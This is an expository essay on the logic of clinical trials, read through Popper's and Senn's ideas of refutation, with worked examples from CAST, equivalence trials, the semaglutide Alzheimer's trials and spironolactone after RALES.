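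Choi argues in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that predictivists of every kind have reason to support preregistration. Predictivists hold that evidence counts more for a theory that predicted it than for one adjusted to fit it. Choi's argument will not persuade anyone who, like Norton, thinks it doesn't matter when a scientist thought of a hypothesis. The argument from hidden tests does not depend on this dispute, because it concerns which results readers get to see.

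Rubin also argues that preregistration does not help with Mayo's kind of severity either, unless researchers stick rigidly to their plans. In the studies he cites from psychology, between 59 and 93 per cent of preregistered studies departed from the plan at least once, and the average over five fields was about three quarters. Researchers often had a good reason. For example, a researcher who planned to use Student's *t*-test, a standard way of comparing two averages, may switch to a variant called Welch's test on finding that one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. Mayo's error rates depend on what would happen if researchers repeated the whole procedure many times. In some repetitions the researcher would use Student's test, in some she would use Welch's, and in some she would meet an unforeseen problem. Rubin concludes that the true error rate is unknown, just as it would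 be without a plan.

Lakens answers that other researchers can look at a departure from the plan, ask what else the researcher could reasonably have done, and see whether the result would have changed. Rubin objects that this deals only with the data collected, not with the hypothetical repetitions. But we can know that an error rate is small without knowing its exact value. Student's and Welch's tests usually give the same result on the same data, and someone who uses only one of them each time cannot have an error rate above the sum of the two tests' rates, which is 10 per cent if each has a rate of 5 per cent. A reader who has the plan can see that the researcher switched tests and work out this limit, but a reader without it cannot tell how many tests she tried.

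## What does a clinical trial refute?

In a clinical trial, investigators give different treatments to comparable patients and record what happens. Often one of the treatments is a placebo, a dummy with no active ingredient. Senn, who worked for the drug company CIBA-Geigy when he wrote his 1991 paper, argued that a trial establishes something much narrower than whether a drug works, and that most people expect more because of a misplaced belief in induction. He said little about probability, because he thought most of the difficulties would remain even if patients responded to treatment with complete regularity.

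### "Not always the same"

Suppose a trial compares treatment A with treatment B. On Senn's account, the aim is to refute a universal statement:

- A always has the same effect as B.

This is falsifiable, because a single group of patients in whom the effects differed would contradict it. If the trial does refute it, its complement must be true:

- A does not always have the same effect as B.

We can deduce only the complement, which does not imply that A is better for every patient in the trial, for most of them, or for anyone outside it.

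Investigators compare averages. If A and B had the same effect on everyone, the averages of two similar groups would differ only by chance, so a difference too large to put down to chance counts against the universal statement that their effects are always the same. The comparison can detect an effect even if the drug doesn't work in everyone. Suppose one drug adds 200 millilitres to the volume of air each patient can breathe out in one second, and another adds 400 in half the patients and nothing in the rest. The average gain is the same, but the second drug's results are more spread out, which makes the test less sensitive. With 36 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 300 millilitres on placebo, the chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level falls from about 80 per cent to just over 70. A significant result still counts against the universal statement. However,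 a comparison of averages would miss the effects of a drug that helped half the patients and harmed the other half equally.

A successful trial replaces a falsifiable statement, that treatments A and B never differ, with its complement, that they differ for at least one patient. Nobody can refute the complement, because it is an existence claim, like "There are white ravens." Senn called this potentially worrying, since a doctor can neither rely on "A and B sometimes differ" when treating a particular patient nor test it. He proposed solving the problem by bringing in theories from outside the trial.

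Mayo rejected this part of the argument in a comment on Senn's *Blood Simple?* (2014), a guest post on her blog. She pointed out that a claim to have found a genuine effect is testable, because other researchers may fail to reproduce the effect. She also thought that Popper, who rested science on reports of particular observations, would never have excluded a counterexample from science. But Mayo and Senn seem to have different statements in mind. "These patients did better on A" is a report that others can check, while "Patients like these will do better on A whenever anyone repeats the trial" is a falsifiable law. Mayo is right that scientists mostly care about the law, but Senn was asking what the trial entails, and it does not entail the law.

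### Control, randomization and blinding

As with any refutation, an auxiliary assumption may be wrong instead of the hypothesis. In a clinical trial, the main such assumption is that the groups differed systematically only in treatment. Investigators use control, randomization and blinding to prevent other systematic differences, and Senn ranks them in that order of importance.

Control means having a comparison group. Worrall (2002), in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, gives the example of a large group of people with colds who take vitamin C and all recover within a week. Their recovery is evidence for vitamin C only if similar people who didn't take it stayed ill for longer. Patients also tend to enter trials when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would improve without treatment, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A control group improves in the same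 way, so the investigators can subtract this improvement without modeling it.

A control group is not enough if the people taking vitamin C were healthier to begin with. Investigators can match the groups for factors they know about, such as age, but not for factors nobody has thought of. Randomization, letting chance decide who gets which treatment, is supposed to deal with the unknown factors. Fisher wrote as if it guaranteed this, and Worrall objects that it cannot in any single trial. Suppose half of 40 patients have a gene that speeds recovery, and chance divides the 40 into two groups of 20. The probability that one group gets at least 13 of the 20 carriers is about 11 per cent. With ten unrelated factors of this kind, the probability that at least one is split that unevenly is about 70 per cent.

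A refutation does not require balanced groups, which, as Worrall rightly says, randomization does not guarantee. In the simplest kind of significance test, the p-value is the proportion of all possible random allocations that would have given a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments had the same effect. Those allocations include the unbalanced ones, which make significance harder to reach in a small trial and account for some of the false positives that the error rate already allows for.

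Senn thought statisticians had concentrated too much on this use of randomization and neglected a simpler one. The investigator decides both how to treat patients and which patients to treat, so readers need some assurance that the treatment made the difference and not the selection. Readers would rightly be suspicious if an investigator insisted on one particular allocation to demonstrate an effect. Worrall's objection does not defeat this reason for randomizing, because although a random allocation may be unlucky, nobody has chosen it to favour the drug.

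Sometimes the other explanations are so weak that we don't need randomization to rule them out. Worrall notes that no randomized trial has tested penicillin for pneumonia, yet no one doubts that it works.

Blinding means that the people who receive or assess a treatment do not know which treatment it is. Senn's example is a laboratory study published in *Nature* in 1988, in which the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and his colleagues reported that an antiserum still acted on basophils, a type of white blood cell, after they had diluted it so far that effectively none of its molecules remained. The antiserum makes the cells degranulate, or release the contents of their granules. In one experiment, an average of 7.7 per cent of the cells degranulated in seven control tubes, compared with 44.8, 42.8 and 45.7 per cent in three tubes with the diluted antiserum.

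Such a gap was very unlikely to arise by chance, but it could arise if the person counting cells under the microscope knew which tubes were which and hoped for a particular answer. Benveniste's team had counted these tubes blind, so the question was whether the blinding had been good enough. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, supervised a repeat with elaborate precautions. The difference disappeared under strict blinding, and Maddox's report called the high-dilution experiments "a delusion". Benveniste disputed this.

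The repeat took away the evidence that extreme dilutions sometimes affect basophils, but it did not refute that claim, which is another existence claim. It also counted against the stronger claim that the effect is reproducible, which Mayo thinks is the one that matters. Blinding was important only because Benveniste reported a difference. If he had claimed that the diluted and the concentrated antiserum had the same effect, a prejudiced observer could have recorded similar figures for every tube without knowing what any of them contained.

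Some evidence from medicine suggests that these precautions matter. *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* surveys research on which features of trials are associated with over- or underestimated effects, and adds double-blinding to its criteria for judging trials. But that research only compares existing trials, so it cannot show that poor blinding caused the errors.

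Nobody can tell from the results alone whether a trial was properly blind or randomized, so readers have to rely on the investigators' account of how they ran it. Senn described this as a matter of scientific trustworthiness. *Deductive Falsification Instead of Inductive Verification As Logical Basis* applies Popper's asymmetry here as well, arguing that one systematic error can refute the claim that a trial's results are valid, although no checklist can verify it. This is a useful warning against treating a trial as permanently sound because it has passed a checklist. It is too strict as a rule for rejecting trials, because a small bias may barely change a large difference.

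### A trial that tests the wrong statement

Flawless randomization and blinding do not help if the investigators vary the wrong thing. Some people with allergic asthma have a second attack, called a late-phase reaction, hours after recovering from the first. Senn describes a common way of testing whether beta-agonists, drugs that quickly widen the airways, protect against this reaction. The investigators recruit patients who seem to have had late-phase reactions before. Each patient inhales an allergen on two occasions, once after taking the drug and once after taking a placebo, without knowing which is which. If the patients breathe better after the drug than after the placebo during the hours when the late reaction is due, the investigators conclude that the drug protects against it.

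Senn called this conclusion "a deductive nonsense". Beta-agonists improve breathing in healthy volunteers too, so the drug would have beaten the placebo even if nobody had inhaled any allergen. Late-phase reactions are also hard to reproduce, and nothing in the trial shows that one took place.

He proposed varying the allergen as well, using a dummy in half the tests, and applying control, randomization and blinding to both the drug and the allergen. The made-up figures below give the average volume of air, in litres, that patients breathe out in one second under three assumptions.

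| What is really going on | Placebo, dummy allergen | Drug, dummy allergen | Placebo, real allergen | Drug, real allergen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late reaction occurs | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| A reaction occurs, and the drug only widens the airways | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| A reaction occurs, and the drug also protects against it | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The usual design gives only the last two columns, where the drug does better in every row. With all four columns, the investigators can compare the drug's benefit with and without the allergen. In the first two rows, the benefit is 0.3 litres in both cases, but in the third it rises to 0.6 litres with the real allergen. Even that increase would not be quite conclusive, since narrowed airways may simply have more room to widen.

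*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a similar problem. Suppose someone believes that swamp gas causes malaria, and tests this by draining the swamps in some districts but not in others. Malaria falls in the drained districts, as the theory predicts. The experiment refutes the claim that draining swamps makes no difference to malaria, but it can't show whether the gas or the mosquitoes cause the disease, because draining removes both.

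### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s many doctors believed that drugs could prevent sudden death after a heart attack by suppressing ventricular ectopy, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. According to Wiki Journal Club, earlier trials had been too small to settle the question. The US National Institutes of Health sponsored a larger one, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), to test encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

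The patients had recently had a heart attack and had extra beats that caused few or no symptoms. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* explains that the investigators first gave them the drugs openly, to find those in whom at least one drug suppressed 80 to 90 per cent of the abnormal beats. Only these patients were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. The main outcome was death or cardiac arrest caused by an abnormal rhythm. This design favoured the belief being tested, because it left out patients whose extra beats the drugs could not control.

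The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients taking them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports the number of deaths after an average of ten months. The survival figures below come from the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), and the remaining figures come from Wiki Journal Club.

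| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Death from shock after another heart attack | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Alive after one year | 90% | 95% |

If the drugs had had the same effect on survival as the placebo, the chance of so large a gap in deaths would have been well below one in a thousand. That was enough to reject the claim that these drugs always have the same effect on survival as a placebo. The trial also counted heavily against the belief that had prompted it, that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more patients died. If the trial had measured only heartbeats, it would have looked like a success, and doctors might have taken it as evidence that the drugs saved lives.

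The investigators did not know why the drugs killed people. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) found that non-fatal problems such as heart failure and further heart attacks were equally common in the drug and placebo groups. Someone could therefore still hold that suppressing extra beats is good for patients, and that encainide and flecainide did some other harm that outweighed the benefit. The investigators tested this explanation. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they continued with moricizine alone and changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped that trial early too, after moricizine had caused extra deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

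The American College of Cardiology's summary advises against giving encainide or flecainide to patients with mild or symptomless arrhythmias after a heart attack. Healio's *Clinical Trials* adds that CAST led to a broader recommendation against giving class IC drugs, which include both, to anyone with coronary artery disease.

### Refutation or measurement?

Refuting "the same as placebo" does not by itself show that the drugs were harmful, since a fall in deaths would have refuted it too. A follower of Popper can instead test another universal statement, such as "these drugs never do worse than a placebo", which CAST also gives good reason to reject. But doctors also want to know how much worse the drugs are, and many researchers think a trial's main purpose is to find this out.

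Rothman and Greenland think that researchers in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, should treat causal inference as measuring an effect rather than deciding whether there is one. They accept Hume's argument and say that even randomized trials provide nothing approaching proof. They also agree that researchers often have to test the null hypothesis, because a claim like "smoking causes cardiovascular disease" is too vague to yield sharp predictions.

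They argue that reducing a trial to a verdict loses information. People often call a set of studies inconsistent because some results are statistically significant and others are not, which Rothman and Greenland consider "completely fallacious". Suppose a trial a fifth the size of CAST had found 13 deaths among 151 patients on the drugs and 5 among 149 on placebo. Unlike CAST, it would have just missed significance at the 5 per cent level, so it would not have refuted anything. Yet its estimate would have been about 5 extra deaths per 100 patients, almost exactly what CAST found.

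They also argue that error is a matter of degree. Nearly every study has nearly every type of error to some extent, so a critic who finds one still has to estimate how much it changes the answer. This is a better guide than the rule that one systematic error refutes a trial's validity.

Schaffner (1993), in *Clinical Trials and Causation*, explains what a trial measures. To say that a drug harmed a patient is to compare what happened with what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, and nobody can observe both. Schaffner follows the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, who replaced this impossible comparison with one between averages. If *Y*ₜ is a patient's outcome with the treatment and *Y*꜀ the outcome without it, then

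average of (*Y*ₜ − *Y*꜀) = average of *Y*ₜ − average of *Y*꜀.

The left side is the average effect of the treatment. Investigators can estimate the right side from two different groups if the groups are comparable, and Schaffner regards randomization as insurance in case they are not. If the treatment and the control had the same effect on everyone, every difference on the left would be zero, and so would the average. An average effect other than zero therefore refutes Senn's universal statement, and the estimate also gives the size of the average effect.

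Schaffner concludes that trials establish "clinical causation", which holds for a population and tells us little about any individual in it. For example, out of every 1,000 patients like those in CAST, about 35 would die within the ten months on placebo and about 83 on the drugs. The drugs might kill 48 people who would otherwise have lived and save nobody, or they might kill 83 such people and save 35 who would otherwise have died. The trial's results can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because both produce the same death rates.

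Neither paper discusses Senn, but his 1991 paper contains an answer to both. He argued that a trial can, in principle, decisively reject a null hypothesis, but that accepting any particular alternative is always tentative. The claim that the drugs cause 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients is one of many possible alternatives. To apply it to other patients, a doctor usually assumes additivity, meaning that the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome. Senn thought that such assumptions could be useful but that no trial could establish them. The margin of error for any prediction based on such an assumption is valid only if the assumption is true.

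Rothman and Greenland's invented figures for head and neck cancer illustrate his point. In them, smoking adds 3 cases a year per 100,000 non-drinkers, but 9 per 100,000 drinkers. A study of non-drinkers could measure the effect of smoking on them perfectly and still give a badly wrong figure for drinkers. Rothman and Greenland say that the strength of an effect depends on how common the other causes are in the population. Schaffner notes that researchers can test additivity by comparing subgroups, which can show that it is false but not that it holds in groups nobody has studied.

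Senn's answer works for future patients but less well for the patients in the trial. With the usual 95 per cent margin of error, CAST found between 2.5 and 7.2 extra deaths per 100 patients. For those patients, this estimate rests on almost the same assumptions as the refutation, namely that chance allocated the treatments and nothing else differed systematically. Senn exempted randomization from his list of assumptions that data cannot establish, because there are only finitely many ways to divide a given set of patients. So anyone who accepts that the drugs and the placebo differed in effect in these patients has much the same reason to accept that the drugs caused extra deaths, and roughly how many.

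A follower of Popper could describe the margin of error as the range of figures that the data do not refute at the 5 per cent level. That is accurate, but it does not distinguish 4.8 extra deaths per 100 from 7.1, although 4.8 fits the data far better.

When investigators stop a trial early, the size of an effect is still less certain than its existence. They tend to stop when the difference happens to look large, so their estimate tends to be too high. Pratt and Moye report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that arrhythmic deaths were 3.6 times as common on encainide and flecainide as on placebo in the interim results. In the final analysis the ratio was 2.64, with a margin of error from 1.60 to 4.36. The refutation still held, but the best estimate of the harm had fallen by more than a quarter.

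## What does a trial that finds no difference show?

If CAST had enrolled a fifth as many patients, the same death rates would have just missed significance. Someone might then have concluded that encainide and flecainide were no more dangerous than a placebo. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, complains that many biologists reason this way, although a conventional p-value can count against the null hypothesis but not for it. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that cutting the number of participants makes a non-significant result more likely but doesn't make the treatments any more alike.

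Suppose researchers compare a new blood-pressure drug with a standard one, giving each to 20 patients. Blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The new drug lowers it by 4 mmHg more than the standard drug, with a standard error of 15 × √(2/20), or about 4.7. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.6 to 13.6 mmHg.

The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes 13, which would be a large advantage, and −5, which would be a clear disadvantage. Anyone who reports "no difference" has chosen zero from this range, even though another value fits the data better.

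Some statisticians instead compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* does this with the Bayes factor, the probability of the data if there is a difference divided by their probability if there is none. It treats a value below 1/3 as evidence that there is no difference and a value near 1 as little evidence either way. The Bayes factor depends on the size of the difference assumed. In the blood-pressure trial, the result is about 1.6 times as probable under no difference as under an advantage of 10, but about 1.4 times as probable under an advantage of 5 as under no difference, so the data barely distinguish these hypotheses.

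### Making a difference the hypothesis to refute

Researchers who want to show that two treatments are alike can swap the hypotheses. In an equivalence trial, they choose a margin *k*, the largest difference they are willing to disregard, and try to refute this statement:

- On average, the effects of the treatments differ by *k* or more.

The usual rule, given in the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), is that the whole 95 per cent confidence interval must lie between −*k* and +*k*. The table applies this rule to four possible results for the blood-pressure drug, with a margin of 3.

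| Patients in each group | Advantage of the new drug | 95% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | −5.6 to 13.6 | No | No |
| 20 | 0.0 | −9.6 to 9.6 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | −0.7 to 1.1 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.4 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the two drugs did equally well, but the trial was too small to exclude a difference of 9. In the last row, the difference between the drugs is statistically significant but too small to matter.

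Both situations arise with generic drugs. Manufacturers give volunteers the generic and the original on different occasions and compare how much of each reaches the blood. Senn explains that regulators accept the generic if the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25, a range he calls arbitrary. If one regulator tests whether the generic is too strong and another tests whether it is too weak, each with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the generic satisfies both when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio lies inside the range. Senn thinks 2.5 per cent for each test would make more sense, because that is the risk regulators take when they approve a new drug.

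A non-inferiority trial tests only whether the new treatment is worse by *k* or more, so only one end of the interval matters. A drug that is no more effective than the standard one can still be useful for patients who cannot tolerate the standard one. Researchers also use this design when giving anyone a placebo would be unethical.

The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose the standard drug reliably lowers blood pressure by 5 more than a placebo, and researchers set the margin, *k*, at 8. A new drug that does nothing would be 5 worse than the standard one, and in a large trial it would pass. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), international guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration adopted, therefore says the margin must not exceed the smallest effect one can rely on the standard drug to have. Researchers usually set it lower, to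 make sure the new drug keeps a good part of the standard drug's benefit.

A successful equivalence trial refutes at most a claim about averages, in which opposite effects on different patients can cancel out. This limits the design's appeal to a follower of Popper, who might welcome it because it appears to establish sameness by refutation.

### Could the trial have found a difference?

Senn raised a deeper objection, that the success of an equivalence trial does not prove the trial competent. He calls a trial competent if it can detect a difference between the treatments when there is one. Finding a real difference proves that a trial is competent, but an equivalence trial succeeds by not finding one.

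Regulators call a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one assay sensitivity, and the FDA guidance lists many ways to lose it. Patients may not take their tablets, may recover without help, or may not have the disease. Each of these makes a good treatment and a bad one look alike. Researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to prevent such faults than those who hope to find one. However, the guidance notes that careless measurement also widens the confidence interval, which makes it harder to show that the treatments are alike.

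Senn also argues that blinding and randomization protect a finding of equivalence less than a finding of difference. Blinding cannot stop an observer from inventing equivalence, as the example of Benveniste's tubes showed. Randomization matters less because an investigator who wanted to hide a difference by choosing who got which drug would have to know its rough size and pick groups that cancelled it out. The argument about randomization is convincing for equivalence trials but less so for non-inferiority trials, where an investigator could give the new drug to the healthiest patients without worrying about making the drug look too good.

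Senn (1993), in *Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies*, turned the objection about competence into a simple probability model. Applied to 400 trials, his figures give 200 that compare equal treatments and 200 that compare unequal ones. Of the 200 trials of unequal treatments, 100 are competent and are assumed to detect the difference every time. The other 300 trials report a difference 5 per cent of the time, by chance.

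| Trials | Report a difference | Report no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with equal treatments | 10 | 190 |
| 100 with unequal treatments, competent | 100 | 0 |
| 100 with unequal treatments, not competent | 5 | 95 |

Of the 115 trials that report a difference, 105 are right, or 91 per cent. Of the 285 that report none, 190 are right, or 67 per cent. Researchers can raise the first figure by using a stricter significance level. The second depends on how many trials are incompetent, and improving the competent ones cannot raise it, because in the model they already detect every real difference. If only a tenth of the trials with unequal treatments were incompetent, the second figure would be 91 per cent. But a trial that reports no difference gives no reason to think it is competent. As Senn puts it, the more we seem to have proved equivalence, the more we should doubt the experiment.

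He concluded that finding that treatments differ is fundamentally different in logic from finding that they are the same, and that "no amount of mathematical juggling" can remove this difference. He admitted that the model is crude, since competence is probably a matter of degree. He also admitted that the asymmetry comes partly from assuming that a trial only has to show that some patients benefit. If it had to show that all patients benefit, competence would also be a problem for trials that find a difference.

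Senn is right that mathematics cannot supply the missing evidence, but another experiment sometimes can. A trial's competence is an auxiliary assumption that researchers can test separately, as astronomers test a telescope on stars whose positions they know. The best way is to add a placebo group. If the standard drug beats the placebo by about as much as usual, the trial could detect at least that difference. It might still miss a difference of another kind. In Senn's example, a new drug is toxic when combined with another medicine, but the trial excludes anyone taking that medicine.

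Doctors often cannot ethically give a placebo when an effective drug exists. Under the EMA draft, a placebo may be justifiable for a limited time if the disease is brief or slow and patients will come to no lasting harm. Otherwise researchers have to rely on earlier trials in which the standard drug beat a placebo, and assume that it works as well in the new trial. Regulators call this the constancy assumption. Researchers can make it more plausible by recruiting similar patients and using the same doses and measurements as in the earlier trials. It is weakest for conditions in which effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo, and the FDA guidance lists depression, anxiety and dementia among them.

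### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates the hormone GLP-1, which helps to control blood sugar. Several studies had linked drugs of this kind to lower rates of dementia in people with type 2 diabetes. Cummings, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)*, cite one study of 176,250 patients in which the odds of dementia were 42 per cent lower among users, and a pooled analysis of 819,511 people in which the risk was 28 per cent lower. These studies were observational, so the people who took the drugs may have differed from other patients in many ways. An analysis of three randomized trials found a reduction of 53 per cent, but it was done after the trials, which were designed to study heart disease.

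Evidence from people who already had Alzheimer's disease was much more limited. According to *GLP‐1 receptor agonists, metabolic syndrome, and Alzheimer's disease*, an earlier trial found that a year of liraglutide, a related drug, did not significantly improve the main outcome, the brain's use of glucose. People taking the drug did do better on one secondary measure of thinking.

Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, then ran two large trials, evoke and evoke+. They enrolled 3,808 people aged 55 to 85 who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and whose test results showed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Half took semaglutide tablets, up to 14 milligrams a day, and half took a placebo. The main outcome was the change over two years in a clinical rating of dementia that runs from 0 to 18 (higher scores mean worse dementia). Each trial had a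 95 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of 0.44 points, or a fifth of the expected decline.

| Trial | Worsening on semaglutide | Worsening on placebo | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| evoke | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.08 | −0.35 to 0.20 | 0.57 |
| evoke+ | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.10 | −0.17 to 0.38 | 0.46 |

A negative difference favours semaglutide. The p-values show only that the trials did not refute "no difference". The confidence intervals are more informative, because neither includes a benefit of 0.44. The trials were meant to find a difference, so nobody had set an equivalence margin, but both would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.44. Averaging the two results gives a difference of 0.01, with an interval from about −0.18 to 0.20. So the drug might still slow the decline by a few per cent, but it is unlikely to slow it by more than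 about 8 per cent.

These figures assume that the trials were competent, and neither included a treatment already known to slow the disease, which would have tested that assumption. Some indirect evidence supports it. People on placebo got worse by more than two points, so there was a decline to slow. Those on semaglutide lost 5.8 per cent of their weight on average, so many of them must have been taking it. Lecanemab, an antibody against amyloid, had done better than a placebo on the same rating scale in an earlier trial, which suggests that the scale can detect a benefit. But about 40 per cent of the semaglutide patients still in the trials after two years were not on the full dose, which weakens the case against that dose.

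The blinding was also imperfect, because weight loss may have revealed who was taking semaglutide. This would have been a serious worry if the drug had appeared to work, since patients and doctors who guessed right would more probably have exaggerated a benefit than hidden one. For the same reason, imperfect blinding is a poor explanation for the trial finding no benefit.

*AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* calls the trials a "falsification". They are strong evidence against the claim that semaglutide tablets slow early Alzheimer's disease by a fifth over two years. They also count against the broader assumption that observational studies and a plausible mechanism are together enough to expect a drug to work in patients with symptoms.

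The evoke and evoke+ trials do not refute the claim that drugs like semaglutide help to prevent dementia in people with diabetes. Everyone in the trials already had symptoms, and only 13.6 per cent had type 2 diabetes. Mecca (2026), in *Considering evoke and evoke+ outcomes for future Alzheimer's disease drug development*, adds that the participants did not have raised levels of inflammation in the body at the start, so lowering those levels may have done little for them. The organizers had opened evoke+ to people with significant damage to the brain's small blood vessels, but only 54 took part. Gray (2026), in *Popular GLP-1 weight loss drugs linked to potential effects on brain health*, quotes the researcher Stina Börchers as saying that people with obesity or type 2 diabetes are the most plausible candidates for a benefit, and that treatment may have to start before much damage has occurred.

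Others attribute the negative result to too little of the drug reaching the brain. *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's* reports that the concentration of semaglutide in the fluid around the brain was less than 0.1 per cent of that in the blood, and calls the result unsurprising. The average concentrations that Cummings and colleagues measured or estimated suggest a figure nearer 0.5 per cent, which is still very little.

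Each of these explanations suggests a new trial that could fail, so none is ad hoc in Popper's sense. Researchers could test a drug that enters the brain more easily, or give semaglutide to people with diabetes who have no symptoms yet. Until they do, the lower rates of dementia among users may mean that the drugs prevent it, or only that doctors prescribed them to people who were less likely to develop it anyway.

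## What must be added before a trial result can guide treatment?

A trial that finds a difference between two treatments shows that they differed in the patients who took part. A doctor's next patient was not in the trial, so choosing a treatment requires a further premise that connects this patient with the patients who were.

Senn denies that trial participants are a random sample of everyone who meets the inclusion criteria, the conditions patients must meet to enter a trial. If they were, statistical theory would connect the sample with the rest, and the criteria could supply that premise, which people often look for there. He imagines asking an investigator for 20 asthma patients aged 18 to 65 whose breathing, on a standard test, is between 60 and 80 per cent of the value predicted for them. The investigator finds 50 in his records, aged 24 to 62 and with values from 65 to 78 per cent,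 and expects to persuade 20 of them to take part. The same 20 people could have entered a trial for patients aged 18 to 75, or one for patients aged 24 to 62, and nobody drew them at random from any of these populations.

In Senn's view, the purpose of inclusion criteria is to pick out patients to whom the investigator is willing, on practical and ethical grounds, to give either treatment. Describing the actual participants more closely does not supply the missing premise either. They all volunteered, and perhaps none of them was between 5 feet 9 and 5 feet 11 tall. A doctor who applied the result only to people just like them would have to exclude patients of that height, and there would be no end to such restrictions.

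Doctors ignore height because they assume it does not alter the drug's effect. Senn concludes that doctors can apply trial results to other patients only by relying on theories like this, any of which may be false. Many regulators expect separate trials in children because the theory that children react like adults has failed in the past. They do not expect separate trials of beta-agonists in people with blood group AB, but they would if a researcher showed that these people responded differently.

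Senn is right about random sampling. But if nobody has tested beta-agonists separately in patients with blood group AB, neither the claim that blood group makes a difference nor the claim that it makes none has been refuted, and he does not explain why doctors should start by assuming it makes none. Presumably they do so because nothing they know about how the drug widens the airways involves blood groups.

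### Spironolactone

Spironolactone blocks aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to salt and get rid of potassium. The Randomised Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), published in 1999, tested whether adding the drug to standard treatment would save lives in severe heart failure. *A landmark for popperian epidemiology* (Koch, Otarola and Kirschbaum, 2005) reports that 822 patients took 25 milligrams a day and 841 took a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of two years, because the risk of death was 30 per cent lower on spironolactone, with a margin of error from 18 to 40 per cent. Hospital admissions for heart failure were 35 per cent lower. Too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart, but fewer than 2 per cent of patients in either group had a serious excess.

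Doctors quickly began prescribing the drug. David Juurlink and his colleagues used health records from Ontario, Canada, to examine what then happened to older patients with heart failure.

| Rate per 1,000 patients | Before RALES | After RALES |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 30 (early 1999) | 149 (late 2001) |
| Hospital admissions for high potassium | 2.4 (1994) | 11.0 (2001) |
| Deaths associated with high potassium | 0.3 (1994) | 2.0 (2001) |

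They estimated that every 1,000 extra prescriptions led to 50 extra admissions. This evidence is weaker than a trial's because it compares a whole population at different times, and one critic suggested that other illnesses might explain the rise. Still, admissions rose along with prescriptions, and the drug was already known to raise potassium. The figures are evidence that spironolactone was less safe in Ontario than in the trial, though they alone do not show whether it did more harm than good there.

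Koch and colleagues treat this as a refutation of RALES. Let *P* be "spironolactone causes few complications from high potassium" and *Q* be "spironolactone will cause few such complications in Ontario". *P* implies *Q*, and *Q* turned out to be false, so *P* is false. They then add a set of auxiliary assumptions, *X*, which lists 17 conditions of the trial. For example, the trial excluded anyone with potassium above 5 millimoles per litre or badly impaired kidneys, and its staff monitored participants' blood closely. They argue that if even one of these conditions did not hold in Ontario, *Q* would be false and *P* would be refuted.

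That gets the logic backwards. Duhem's argument implies that the failure of *Q* shows only that *P* and *X* are not both true, so *P* may still be true if *X* is false. Smaller clinical studies had already found doctors giving spironolactone to patients whom RALES would have excluded, and the most likely explanation of the Ontario figures is that doctors there did the same. If the figures are right, they refute the much broader claim that the drug rarely causes dangerous potassium levels in people with heart failure, whoever they are and however closely their doctors monitor them. RALES never implied this broader claim, and Koch and colleagues come close to saying so when they call the transfer of its results to Ontario "a logical error".

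The doctors neglected something they had good reason to believe, that a drug which makes the body retain potassium is more dangerous in people whose kidneys already struggle to remove it. Going beyond what the trial entails doesn't fully explain their mistake, because applying the result to a new patient who met all 17 conditions would also do that. The case therefore fits Senn's account better than the refutation in the paper's title. Andreoletti, in *Clinical Trials and Drug Regulation*, likewise says that applying a result in a new setting requires knowledge of how the treatment works and of the setting.

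Koch and colleagues also suggest that inclusion and exclusion criteria can partly serve to protect a hypothesis from refutation. Criteria can do this if someone adds them after a failure, but RALES had its criteria from the start, and a claim restricted to patients who meet them is still testable. Koch and colleagues propose such a test themselves when they turn the conditions into a clinical guideline and predict that complications will be rare where doctors follow it.

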